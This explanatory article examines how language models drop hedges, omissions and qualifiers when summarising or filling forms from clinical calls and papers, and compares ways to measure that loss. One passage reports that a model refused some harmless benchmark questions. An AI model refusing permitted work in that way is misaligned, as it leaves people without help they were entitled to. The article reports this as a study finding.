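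The true loss was almost certainly larger. Li counted a fact as lost only if none of its distinctive words, numbers or dates appeared anywhere in the finished file. If the file noted that a man owns a work harness, this test would count the fact that he blacks out when he wears it as preserved. The conversation with the 18 lost facts had 2,553 facts in total, and its finished file was 6,329 characters long, or about two and a half characters per fact. Even if many of the facts repeated one another, the file can't have stated most of them in full. The audit also began with the list of facts, so it couldn't detect anything the model had left off that list in the first step.

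Another of Li's experiments suggests that the finished file lacked much of the detail found in the original list of facts and the raw conversations. The assistant answered 78.0% of questions about the conversations correctly when it could consult all three. Without the file, its score fell by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Without the list of facts it fell by 9.3 points, and without the raw conversations by 7.3.

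Models can also overuse overflow fields, just as they overuse "other", although an overflow field at least keeps some of the speaker's words. In an earlier design that rewrote the file after every conversation, Li found that the model used the notes as an "escape hatch" for facts that belonged in typed fields.

Software that reads only typed fields misses any fact stored in the notes. In one of Li's examples, a user mentions a severe penicillin allergy, and ten months later a doctor prescribes her amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. A short program compares the drug class of each medicine with the drug class of each allergy, finds "penicillin" in both and raises an alert. If the model had put the allergy in the notes instead, the program would not have raised an alert.

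The clinic would have the same problem with an overflow field. The harness caller's record could include the note "only happens in work harness; wife reports possibly two blank spells", but the booking software would not use it and would still offer him a routine appointment, unless a nurse happened to read the note first.

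## What studies of summaries show

The note in an overflow field is a summary. The model writes it without a list of questions to answer, so it chooses both the facts and the wording, and either choice can mislead readers of the record. Researchers have measured how often summaries mislead in these ways, though mostly with scientific papers and medical consultations rather than telephone calls.

### Misleading without a false sentence

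Suppose a model sums up the harness caller's statement as "Brother had heart trouble at forty. No chest pain today." His words support both sentences, so the summary is faithful, but it is badly incomplete because it leaves out the blank spells.

Another model might write "He doesn't think he has passed out. No chest pain today." Both sentences are accurate and keep their qualifiers. But the summary omits the wife's report, so a nurse who reads it has less reason to suspect a blackout than one who heard the call. The summary as a whole makes a stronger claim than the spoken statement, which a sentence-by-sentence check would not reveal.

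### Scientific findings that grow broader

Scientists limit their claims by giving the people they studied, the dose and the length of the trial. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models keep such limits. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them of abstracts from leading journals and 600 of full medical articles. Two coders then looked for three kinds of broad claim in the originals and the summaries:

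- A *generic* describes a whole category without a number, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense result sounds true in general, whereas the past tense refers to the people in one study.
- A recommendation tells readers what to do, whereas a description only reports what happened.

A text with at least one of these counted as "generalised". A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the others (κ of 0.79 to 0.95).

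One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes when given at two specific weekly doses. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and omitted the doses and the 26-week period.

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts were already generalised. The table shows how many more summaries than abstracts were generalised for the four newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested with all three prompts in March 2025.

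| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +56 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +55 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +48 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +19 | +4 |

The paper's headline figure, overgeneralisation in 26% to 73% of cases, comes from the first three rows. The upper end is slightly too low for the worst result, because 20 abstracts were already generalised and LLaMA broadened 73 of the other 80 (91%) when told to avoid inaccuracies. The range doesn't apply to all models. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4.5 added 21 generalised summaries and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 20, while the older Claude 2 added none.

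Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised summary. Most models got worse, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. A setting that makes a model's output less random cut the odds by 76%.

They also compared the models' summaries of 100 clinical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise research for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts. The difference in frequency is smaller than that may sound. If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalised, for example, about 68% of the models' would be, a little over twice as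 many. The comparison also left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts, and press officers might well write more broadly than these experts do.

Other research seems to favour the models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred models' summaries to human ones and found fewer fabrications in them, though it disputes that this settles the matter. Both sets of results can be true, because a reader may prefer the smoother sentence about dulaglutide without noticing that it omits the 26 weeks.

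### When is a broader claim an error?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts these measurements but objects to treating every broader claim as a mistake. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader claims went beyond the original, not whether they were justified. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and scientists generalise much further in their discussion sections. If readers want a summary to explain what a finding means, the summary is supposed to broaden the finding somewhat.

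The coding treats slight and serious changes alike. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated with". That counted as one overgeneralisation, as did the dulaglutide summary. The objection about abstracts is weaker for the full articles. The models' summaries still had 6.72 times the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the articles themselves.

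Purpose is a much weaker defence for broadening a claim when the source is a caller. A broader claim about a drug may be right because other trials support it, and a reader can look them up. If a caller denies chest pain only for today, the clinic has no other source to support a general denial, and the nurse will assume that he made one.

### Hedges in newer models' summaries

No one seems to have repeated the full experiment on models released in 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The models didn't reliably broaden its claims, though he calls the test anecdotal. A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), found that ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek judged generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" more credible and more widely applicable than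 laypeople did. Laypeople rated them higher than most scientists did. This might explain why models use generics so freely in summaries, but the study didn't test how models write.

The closest test on somewhat newer models concerns diagnoses. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) used keyword rules to find 9,184 phrases in 1,200 clinical documents that paired a medical finding with a cue to its certainty, such as "possible pneumonia". Three models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b) summarised the documents for a colleague taking over the patient's care and rewrote them for patients. Each model did both tasks twice, once with a plain prompt and once with instructions to add nothing and keep hedged statements hedged. The table gives the range across the three models.

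| Task | Findings kept | Same certainty (of those kept) | Made definite (of those kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, plain prompt | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, told to keep hedges | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, plain prompt | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, told to keep hedges | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

With the plain prompt, fewer than a quarter of the findings appeared in the summary with their original certainty. A summary has to leave things out, so the missing findings are not all errors. The changes in certainty are harder to excuse, and almost all of them made the finding more certain. Models made a finding less certain in about 2% of cases at most.

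These rates are rough. Reviewers found that the keyword rules labelled 82% of a sample correctly. About a third of the phrases were flat denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the figures mix lost hedges with lost negations. If the scoring software missed reworded hedges such as "the doctors aren't sure yet", the reported losses would be too high, especially for the patient versions.

Telling models to keep hedges helped in every case Du and colleagues tested, but asking for accuracy made most of Peters and Chin-Yee's models worse. The reason may be that the first instruction named the words to preserve, while "do not introduce any inaccuracies" did not define an inaccuracy. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and texts.

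In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used Qwen2-7B, a small model from 2024, to summarise transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I wonder", appeared about 80% less often in the summaries. Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became more frequent, but not by nearly enough to make up for the loss. The summaries read more like an official explanation than like someone talking, but they weren't simply more assertive, because words of certainty also became rarer.

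A second model then had to decide whether each video was misleading. It missed one of the 64 misleading videos when given the full transcripts and 32 when given the summaries. Its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 54.1%, although calling every video misleading would have scored 86%. The summaries had also lost emotional and social language, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing hedges alone. One researcher labelled all the videos, and both models are small and old. Still, software that acts on a summary can't use the speaker's manner as evidence if the summary leaves it out.

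### Omissions in consultation notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, checked consultation notes line by line. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes across 18 experiments, each using 25 transcripts of mostly mock consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The team then graded the risk of each major error by combining its likelihood with the severity of the harm it could cause, on a scale that went up to deaths.

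The doctors found fabrications in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and judged 44% of them major. In 30% of the fabrications, the note contradicted a relevant fact. The notes also wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and the doctors judged 17% of these omissions major. They had no category specifically for lost hedges.

The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show how much more common omissions are than fabrications. Notes averaged 3.8 omissions and 0.4 fabrications. Fabrications were more likely to be major, but there were still over three times as many major omissions (286 versus 84). The omission rate also looks low partly because transcripts contain greetings and small talk that don't belong in a note.

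Asgari and colleagues changed the prompts between experiments, and some changes had large effects. Each row compares two sets of 25 notes.

| Change | Fabrications | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific rules for prose notes | 4 to 1 (major only) | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Listing facts before writing the note | 4 to 25 (major only) | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |
| Better instructions for notes in JSON | 4 to 3 (all) | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

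The more specific rules required GPT-4 to include important denials, preserve quantities and mark a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript didn't give it. The new prompt also dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death". Listing the facts first made the notes much worse, perhaps because any fact missing from the list was unlikely to appear in the note.

All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and their first prompts came from the company's product. They also refined and scored the prompts on the same few consultations, so the best results may not hold on new ones. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such research, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published fabrication rates in medical summaries. This study's figure is the lowest in that range. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested their systems on data from elsewhere.

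*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. The physicians reported an omission in 18% of these notes, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had got wrong or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3% of them, they rated an error as a potentially serious risk if left uncorrected.

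Several errors involved lost qualifiers. One draft listed the spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Another changed a conditional instruction about continuing a medicine to "take for one month". A third left out the patient's reported weight loss and fatigue, an omission the physician rated 4 out of 5 for severity.

The Davis physicians reported omissions in 18% of notes, far fewer than the 3.8 per note that Asgari and colleagues found, but the methods are hardly comparable. The Davis physicians were volunteers who judged their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, and counted only what they would have written down themselves. They could easily have forgotten a passing remark that a line-by-line check would find. Physicians also may not always correct drafts carefully. They left 15% of the 960 notes with editing data exactly as the scribe had drafted them.

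Sometimes an interpreter leaves out information before it reaches the AI scribe. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested this in simulated consultations where interpreters made scripted mistakes. One scribe reproduced six of the nine omissions in its note, and another reproduced seven. A note can therefore match what the interpreter said and still leave out something the patient said. Summaries of asylum interviews carry the same risk.

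### What human editors leave out

In a study by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians also left out details when they wrote notes from transcripts. Their notes contained fewer omissions than the model's but slightly more fabrications.

*Large Language Model–Enabled Editing of Patient Audio Interviews* (Bains, Rapuri and colleagues, 2026) looked at details that are less obviously medical. Chaplains at Johns Hopkins Hospital interview patients, or relatives if a patient can't speak, about what the patient likes to be called, what brings them joy and peace, and what the medical team needs to know. They cut each recording to about 75 seconds so that staff can get to know the person. The study compared three edits of each of 24 interviews. An expert made the first, a medical student with an hour's training made the second, and for the third GPT-4o chose passages from a transcript for software to splice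 together.

A reviewer scored the content out of 5 without knowing who had edited each version. The expert averaged 4.83, the students 3.63 and GPT-4o 3.20. The difference between the students and GPT-4o wasn't significant, but with one reviewer and 24 interviews, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The students took half an hour per interview and GPT-4o took under ten seconds.

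Compared with the expert's edits, the students' and GPT-4o's often left out who the patient was and the context of the answers. GPT-4o cut a relative's remark that a patient "loves to teach" and is a pastor. A student cut the remark that a patient has "a little bit of a trust issue with the medical field", though it seems a fairly direct answer to the question of what the team needs to know.

The software used only original recordings, so it couldn't reword a hedge or invent a sentence, but it could still distort the portrait by what it selected. The study therefore tests whether exact quotations alone would prevent distortion.

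### From summaries to forms

A form specifies what the model should look for, which should reduce omissions. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* replaces a general request for a summary with a fixed set of questions about heart failure patients. In a small trial, physicians using the results often reviewed records faster without becoming less accurate. Asgari and colleagues' JSON notes, which also had set fields, ended up with no major omissions.

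Counts from a task much closer to form-filling support the same conclusion. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with video and sound filled in simulated medication histories. Of 2,160 data points, it got 36 wrong and left out 10, whereas GPT-4's consultation notes had nine omissions for every fabrication. The camera probably reduced omissions, since the scribe could see things that nobody read aloud. Some of the wrong entries may come from misheard drug names rather than extraction errors.

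One of the 36 was a prawn allergy that the scribe recorded as "nil known". A false denial is usually more dangerous than an omission, so a form may have fewer omissions than a summary and still cause more harm through some of its remaining errors.

The advantage doesn't extend to details that no question covers, such as the work harness. The chaplains' interviews show that even with questions, the important part of an answer can be lost.

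Whether a model makes a statement stronger than it was depends largely on the values it is allowed to record. A model can keep "possibly" in a summary, and an instruction to do so helped Du and colleagues' models considerably, but a yes-or-no field can't hold the word whatever the instruction. The clinic's form also has no room for the numbers and past tenses that Peters and Chin-Yee found missing from summaries.

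A form with a field for certainty might preserve certainty levels better than a summary does. Du and colleagues also showed Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short passages and asked it which of five levels of certainty each finding had. It picked the right level 78% of the time. When it summarised whole documents, it preserved the level for only 46% of the findings it kept, or 63% when told to keep hedges. It seems able to identify many hedges that it leaves out of its summaries.

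Classifying one short passage is easier than summarising a long document, so the gap overstates how much a certainty field would help. Gemini also did worst on "possible", the level a record would most often need when a caller says "maybe". A fairer test would give a model the same calls twice, once to summarise and once to enter in a form with a certainty field, and compare how many hedges remain in each version.

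## How to measure the distortion

Most studies score a form by *field accuracy*, the share of fields whose value matches the reference label. This score doesn't count hedges, so it can't be used to compare how many remain in a form and in a summary. It also depends on who sets the labels. The nurse who left the harness caller's first two fields blank agrees with the naive record on one field in four, so the record scores 25%. A nurse who has to answer every question might reasonably enter "no" in both fields. Against her labels, the same record scores 75%, even though it still omits the wife's report and the "not today".

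### Wrong and mismatched labels

In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) took their reference labels from a cancer research database that hospital staff had filled in by hand. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, read German notes on 100 men with prostate cancer and filled in 61 fields for each, such as tumour stage and date of diagnosis. The researchers developed the prompts on 90 of the men and tested them on the other ten, for whom 83.8% of the fields matched the reference labels. They also sorted the results into six outcomes.

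| Reference label | Model's entry | Share of test fields |
|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | 79.0% |
| Unknown | Unknown | 4.8% |
| A value | A different value | 8.6% |
| A value | Unknown | 2.0% |
| Unknown | A value | 3.0% |
| Left empty | A value | 2.5% |

The model seldom missed a value that staff had recorded, but it entered a different one about four times as often.

The last two rows count as model errors, though the mistake may be in the reference. For 24 of the 90 development patients, staff had left out the date of the first ECOG score, a rating of how well a cancer patient copes with daily life. The researchers checked the notes and found the date for 23 of these patients. The model had entered a date for all 24 and was right in 14 cases, but all 24 counted as errors in the field accuracy score.

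A medical physicist checked the staff's entries for the ten test patients and corrected about 7.5% of them before scoring the model. So the staff were right on about 92.5% of the fields, and the model was right on 83.8%. A perfect model scored against the uncorrected entries would have reached only about 92.5%.

Checking the reference labels didn't remove every problem. Nine of the ten reference dates of diagnosis fall on the first of a month, probably because the notes gave only a month or a year and the database required a full date. If so, these labels turn vague dates into exact ones, and a model that does the same is scored as correct.

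A correct entry can also fail to match a correct label. In *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, Karim and Uzuner (2026) had GPT-5.2 fill a schema of 193 nursing observations from 199 synthetic transcripts, and reached an F1 score of 80.4%. They counted 608 entries that matched no label, 159 of them because some identifiers were "03" in the labels but "3" in the system's output. The same difference accounted for 147 of the 485 labels that no entry matched. If those entries were otherwise correct, the F1 score should have been about 86%. Corbeil and colleagues, who created the transcripts, had reported 88.3% for the older GPT-4o, so differences in preparation and scoring may matter more here than the choice of model.

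Agreement with the labels was lowest for free text. The labels contained twelve descriptions of pain, and none of GPT-5.2's descriptions matched one word for word. Differences in labelling conventions also reduced agreement. The labellers used the field "secondary diagnosis" three times and the model used it 61 times, often for relevant information that the labellers didn't think belonged there. A count of "fabrications" from these figures would include many entries that the transcript supports.

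### Easy questions raise the average

Hospitals in the United States report heart procedures to a national registry by answering hundreds of questions about each patient. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, sorted these questions by difficulty, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the more complex ones and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones, using the records of 25 patients. For each group of questions, the models received only the documents that experienced staff had chosen as relevant. Two certified specialists answered every question independently and settled their differences before seeing any of the models' output.

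The models gave 4,171 answers, and 89.6% were right. The average falls to 84.0% when every question counts equally, because the easy questions apply to more patients. Accuracy averaged 96% on questions about whether a patient had received a drug or suffered a particular event, and 62% on questions about when something happened, though the second figure rests on only four questions. The models identified diabetes correctly every time but gave the right reason for the patient's visit to the catheterisation laboratory in 12% of cases.

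The models were instructed to decline when they weren't confident, but they declined 1% of the time overall and 4.9% on the timing questions, so they guessed on most of the questions they got wrong. All four researchers work for or advise Carta Healthcare, which ran the study, but the result doesn't make the technology look good.

A clinic's average accuracy can hide lost hedges. Suppose 1,000 people call, and 950 give a plain answer about blackouts while 50 hedge. A model that records every plain answer correctly but turns every hedge into a flat "yes" or "no" is 95% accurate. A model that makes 50 errors at random has the same accuracy but keeps nearly all the hedges.

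An F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can hide large differences in how much models miss. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight models with human reviews of 10,659 hospital admissions. Llama-3-70B found 96% of the conditions that the reviewers had recorded, and 70% of the conditions it reported were right. For Phi 4, the figures were 81% and 77%. Both models have an F1 score of about 0.8, but Phi 4 missed nearly five times as many conditions. Both models are old, but F1 scores can hide the same kind of difference between newer ones.

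### From single answers to whole calls

A small error rate per field becomes a larger one per record. If a model gets each field wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, then the chance that a record with n fields contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1% and n = 20, about 18% of records contain an error.

Errors in the steps before extraction add to this. In Dalmia and colleagues' tests of FormBharo, the Hindi telephone agent, GPT-5.5 handled 99.8% of single replies correctly when given accurate transcripts, and 99.95% of the fields in its completed forms were correct. With transcripts from three commercial speech recognisers, the share of correct fields fell to between 84.7% and 90.0%.

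A score for one step is a poor guide to the accuracy of the finished form, because later steps can fix errors. Gemini 3 Flash was right on only 96.0% of the replies in accurate transcripts, but its completed forms had no errors. Its mistakes were numbers in the wrong format, which the agent's ordinary code converted. The callers in these tests read scripted, well-formed answers, so the figures don't cover callers who correct themselves halfway through an answer.

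In the last quarter of 2025, Hippocratic AI had human experts check the finished records from a random 2.5% of the real calls handled by its Polaris system. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the experts corrected 0.117% of fields in one period and 0.17% in another. The share of calls with at least one corrected field was 0.58% in the first period and 0.44% in the second. Speech recognition or the surrounding software caused the errors in 60% of the calls that had them, for example when nobody had switched on form-filling for the call. The extraction model caused the errors in the other 40%.

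This is a vendor's audit of its own product, but its strengths are that the calls were real and the company chose them at random. The uncertainty in these rates depends on the number of calls sampled, which the company doesn't give alongside them.

### Would a reviewer notice a missing hedge?

One of these experts, reviewing the harness caller's record, would see "loss of consciousness: no" and hear "I don't think I've passed out" on the recording. If the form allows only "yes" and "no", she would probably leave the entry alone because "no" is closer, and the audit would count the field as correct. Accuracy can therefore be 99.9% even when every hedge in every call is lost, if the form has nowhere to put them.

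It also matters whether reviewers see an answer before they decide. Mukherjee and colleagues write that the experts "re-checked" each field, which suggests that they could see the software's value while deciding. A reviewer who can see the value needs a reason to object, and she has little reason to object to a plausible "no". Matheson and colleagues' specialists, by contrast, had to decide before they saw an answer.

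The audit's rates also combine very different fields. Polaris collects names, telephone numbers and email addresses as well as answers to health questions, and it asks patients to confirm the details where an error would be most serious. People rarely hedge when giving their own telephone number. If one field in fifty contained a hedge and the software dropped a tenth of those hedges, this alone would cause errors in 0.2% of all fields, more than either published total.

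A company could estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some. It would change "unsure" to "no" in some records and mix the altered records into the reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers caught 10 of 40 planted errors, they would be finding about a quarter of such errors, and the true number would be about four times the number they had reported.

Labelling rules can hide a lost qualifier even from careful reviewers who work independently. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) had three lung specialists and twelve models follow the same written rules to answer ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients' notes. The specialists' individual answers matched the answers they later agreed on 96.2% of the time, and seven of the models did about as well.

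One question was whether a patient had interstitial lung disease (ILD), which inflames or scars the lungs. The rules required "yes" for "ILD of uncertain etiology", meaning that doctors didn't know the cause. They also required "yes" if the patient took one of two drugs for the disease, even if the note contained no diagnosis. These rules make sense for finding patients to put on a register, but "yes" scored as correct whether it meant a firm diagnosis, a disease without a known cause or a guess from a prescription.

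### Scoring by type of qualifier

A more direct method is to have someone mark every qualifier in a set of transcripts, sort them by type and check which ones remain in the record. The score for each type is the number kept divided by the number marked. For the harness caller's naive record, the result looks like this:

| Type | Words in the statement | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "don't … passed out", "No chest pain" | 2 of 2 |
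| Person concerned | "My brother" | 1 of 1 |
| Hedge | "I don't think", "maybe" | 0 of 2 |
| Time | "not today", "at forty" | 0 of 2 |
| Source | "my wife says" | 0 of 1 |
| Condition | "only happens when I wear my work harness" | 0 of 1 |

The detail about the brother counts as kept because the field is called "family history", so nobody will think the caller had the heart trouble himself. The separate rows are more useful than a total of three out of nine because they show a developer what to repair.

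In *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) applied a related method to hospital discharge summaries. Human annotators had marked every passage that contained a medical decision, such as a change of medicine or advice to the patient, and assigned each one to a category. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to find these passages. A passage counted as found only if the model chose the same category and exactly the same words as the annotators.

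The model found 48% of the passages overall. It found 37% of those with a hedge and 48% of those without, and 40% of those with a negation and 49% of those without. Hedges are common in some kinds of decision and rare in others, so Elgaar and Amiri used a regression to account for the kind of decision and other features of the wording. In that regression, neither hedges nor negations had a clear effect.

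Narrative style did matter, which they measured by the share of common words such as "the", "you" and "if". The model found 58% of the most clipped passages and 24% of the most narrative ones. In the regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of common words cut the odds of finding a passage by about 43%. Sentences like "If you experience chest pain, you should call your doctor" tend to contain both common words and hedges, which may be why hedged passages looked harder to find.

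Much of the difficulty was deciding where a passage began and ended. When any passage that overlapped with the annotators' by at least half counted as a match, the model found 71%, and the gap between clipped and narrative passages shrank from 34 percentage points to 12. But this looser rule could miss lost hedges. It would count "passed out" as a match for "maybe passed out" because they share two of three words.

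This result is worrying for voice agents because people on the telephone talk in narrative sentences, although current models may not share RoBERTa's weakness. The study also measured whether the model found hedged passages, but a system can find one and still drop the hedge when it fills in a field. To measure that loss, the annotators would have to compare each hedge with the stored value.

### Paired statements

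The hedged and unhedged passages that Elgaar and Amiri compare are about different things, which complicates the comparison. A tester can avoid this problem by writing two statements that differ in a single qualifier and giving each to the model separately. Any systematic difference between the two records must then come from that qualifier.

| What changes | First statement | Second statement | Clinic's form |
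|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I've had chest pain" | "I haven't had chest pain" | yes / no |
| Person | "My brother had a heart thing" | "I had a heart thing" | yes / no |
| Hedge | "I haven't passed out" | "I don't think I've passed out" | no / no |
| Time | "No chest pain" | "No chest pain today" | no / no |

The last column shows what a careful nurse would enter in the clinic's form if she had to answer every question. In each of the last two pairs, she has to enter the same value for both statements, so no model filling in the form could record the difference either. A developer can therefore test a schema by hand in this way before choosing a model.

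Suppose the clinic adds "unsure" to the blackout field and tests a model on 20 pairs of statements that differ only in a hedge. A model that ignores hedges writes "no" for all 40 statements, so it gets 20 statements right but only one statement in each pair. The test should also include pairs whose difference shouldn't affect the record, such as "my work harness" and "my harness". Otherwise a model that changes its answers at the slightest rewording could look sensitive to meaning.

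*Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (Yan and Liu, 2026) presents a test of this kind for Chinese online consultations. It has 300 pairs of statements: 100 differ in a negation, 100 in a degree of certainty, 50 in the person concerned and 50 in how specific a detail is. In one pair, the patient "has confirmed HIV infection" in one statement and "is suspected of having HIV infection" in the other. The model is given the two statements separately, in random order, and must get both right. Yan and Liu have not yet published results for current models.

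Their test would also need an adjustment to measure lost hedges. It grades how sensitive each piece of information is, and a suspected infection gets the same grade as one that doctors have ruled out, so a model could confuse the two and still get full marks for the sensitivity grade. The model also has to report whether the infection is confirmed, suspected or negated, and scoring that answer separately would reveal the confusion.

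Software can produce many more pairs. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a general benchmark of 105,048 pairs that a program built by adding negations to existing questions. The benchmark's builders dropped questions with more than one right answer, since a second valid answer to the original could pass for a correct answer to the negated version. They also kept all versions of a question in the same part of the data, so that a model couldn't be trained on one version and tested on another. Hedges are harder to add by rule, because a misplaced "maybe" doesn't sound like something a caller would say.

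### Right once or right every time

A model may also pass a test by luck, since the same input doesn't always produce the same answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters on questions that people find easy. They wrote 136 questions about text and images, with three close variants of each, and gave all 544 to 18 models six times. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of n, the chance that k of those answers, drawn at random, are all correct is

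C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. Say a model fills in the harness caller's blackout field correctly in five runs out of six. Its single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four runs are all correct is 5/15, or 33%. If it does equally well on three variants of his statement, the chance that all 16 runs are correct is 0.33⁴, or about 1%.

Kelly and colleagues used this stricter measure, with four runs of each of the four versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because Claude refused to answer some harmless questions. Images caused most of the problems, and on text alone the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure.

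The benchmark includes only questions that at least one model got wrong, so ordinary calls should produce fewer failures. But one pattern could matter for unusual callers. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and ignored the detail that made the question different. Recording a work harness as exertion would be a similar mistake, although riddles are very different from telephone calls.

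A clinic fills in each record only once, so single-try accuracy is the right guide to how many errors to expect. Repeated runs help to separate consistent errors from occasional ones. About half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Software could catch many of the occasional errors by filling in the form twice and passing any disagreement to a person, but it would miss the consistent ones because the two answers would agree.

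### Asking the transcript and the record the same questions

In another test, someone who has heard the call but hasn't looked at the form writes questions about what a reader needs to know. One person answers them using only the transcript, and another using only the record. Both may answer "can't tell".

| Question | From the transcript | From the naive record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has he passed out? | He doesn't think so | No | Strengthening |
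| Has anyone seen an attack? | His wife, perhaps two | Can't tell | Omission |
| Has he had chest pain this week? | Not today; otherwise unclear | No | Strengthening |
| What brings it on? | Wearing his work harness | Exertion | Fabrication |
| Has a close relative had heart trouble? | Yes, it seems | Yes | Nearly the same |

Unlike field accuracy, this method can detect the loss of a detail that has no field. It can also detect a record that is misleading as a whole even though each entry is defensible. Wake and colleagues' experiment with health videos was in effect a test of this kind with a single question, whether the video was misleading.

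The result depends on the questions. If the person writing the questions looks at the form first, she will tend to ask about its fields, and the test will miss the harness, which the record left out. The questions should also come from different people who use the records, since a doctor and a booking clerk would ask about different things. Two people may understand the same transcript differently, so it helps to have two people answer from it and see how often they disagree.

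### Checking support in both directions

In the last method, which needs no list of questions, a checker decides whether the statement supports each claim in the record, then whether the record supports each claim in the statement. The first pass tests faithfulness and the second tests completeness. Together they also show whether a change made a claim stronger or weaker.

| Statement supports record | Record supports statement | Usual meaning | Example |
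|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing lost | "I haven't passed out" → no |
| Yes | No | Omission | "only … when I wear my work harness" → other |
| No | Yes | Strengthening | "No chest pain today" → no |
| No | No | Fabrication | "only … when I wear my work harness" → exertion |

An empty record passes the first check and a strengthened claim passes the second, so a tester needs both.

Some entries don't fit into one row. If "My brother had a heart thing at forty" is recorded as "yes" for family history of heart disease, both checks fail. The statement doesn't quite support the entry, because the "thing" could have been a harmless palpitation, and the entry doesn't show that the relative was a brother or that he was forty. The entry is too strong in one respect and too vague in another, but it is not an invention. Splitting the statement into smaller claims (a relative had something wrong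 with his heart, the relative was the speaker's brother, he was forty) makes the checks clearer but takes longer.

Hedges need a separate rule. A caller who is asked whether a man has passed out might say "I don't think so", which the record turns into "No". Read literally, the first is about the caller's belief and the second is about the man's condition, so a strict checker could decide that neither supports the other and call the entry a fabrication. It is more useful to compare how certain the two versions are. "No" is more certain than "I don't think so", so the entry counts as strengthening.

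### When annotators disagree

All four methods depend on human judgement at some stage, and people disagree most about hedged statements. The two specialists in Matheson and colleagues' study agreed on about 98% of answers before discussing them. The researchers take this as evidence that the hard questions had right answers that the models missed. They argue that if the records had been ambiguous, the specialists should have disagreed nearly as often as the models were wrong.

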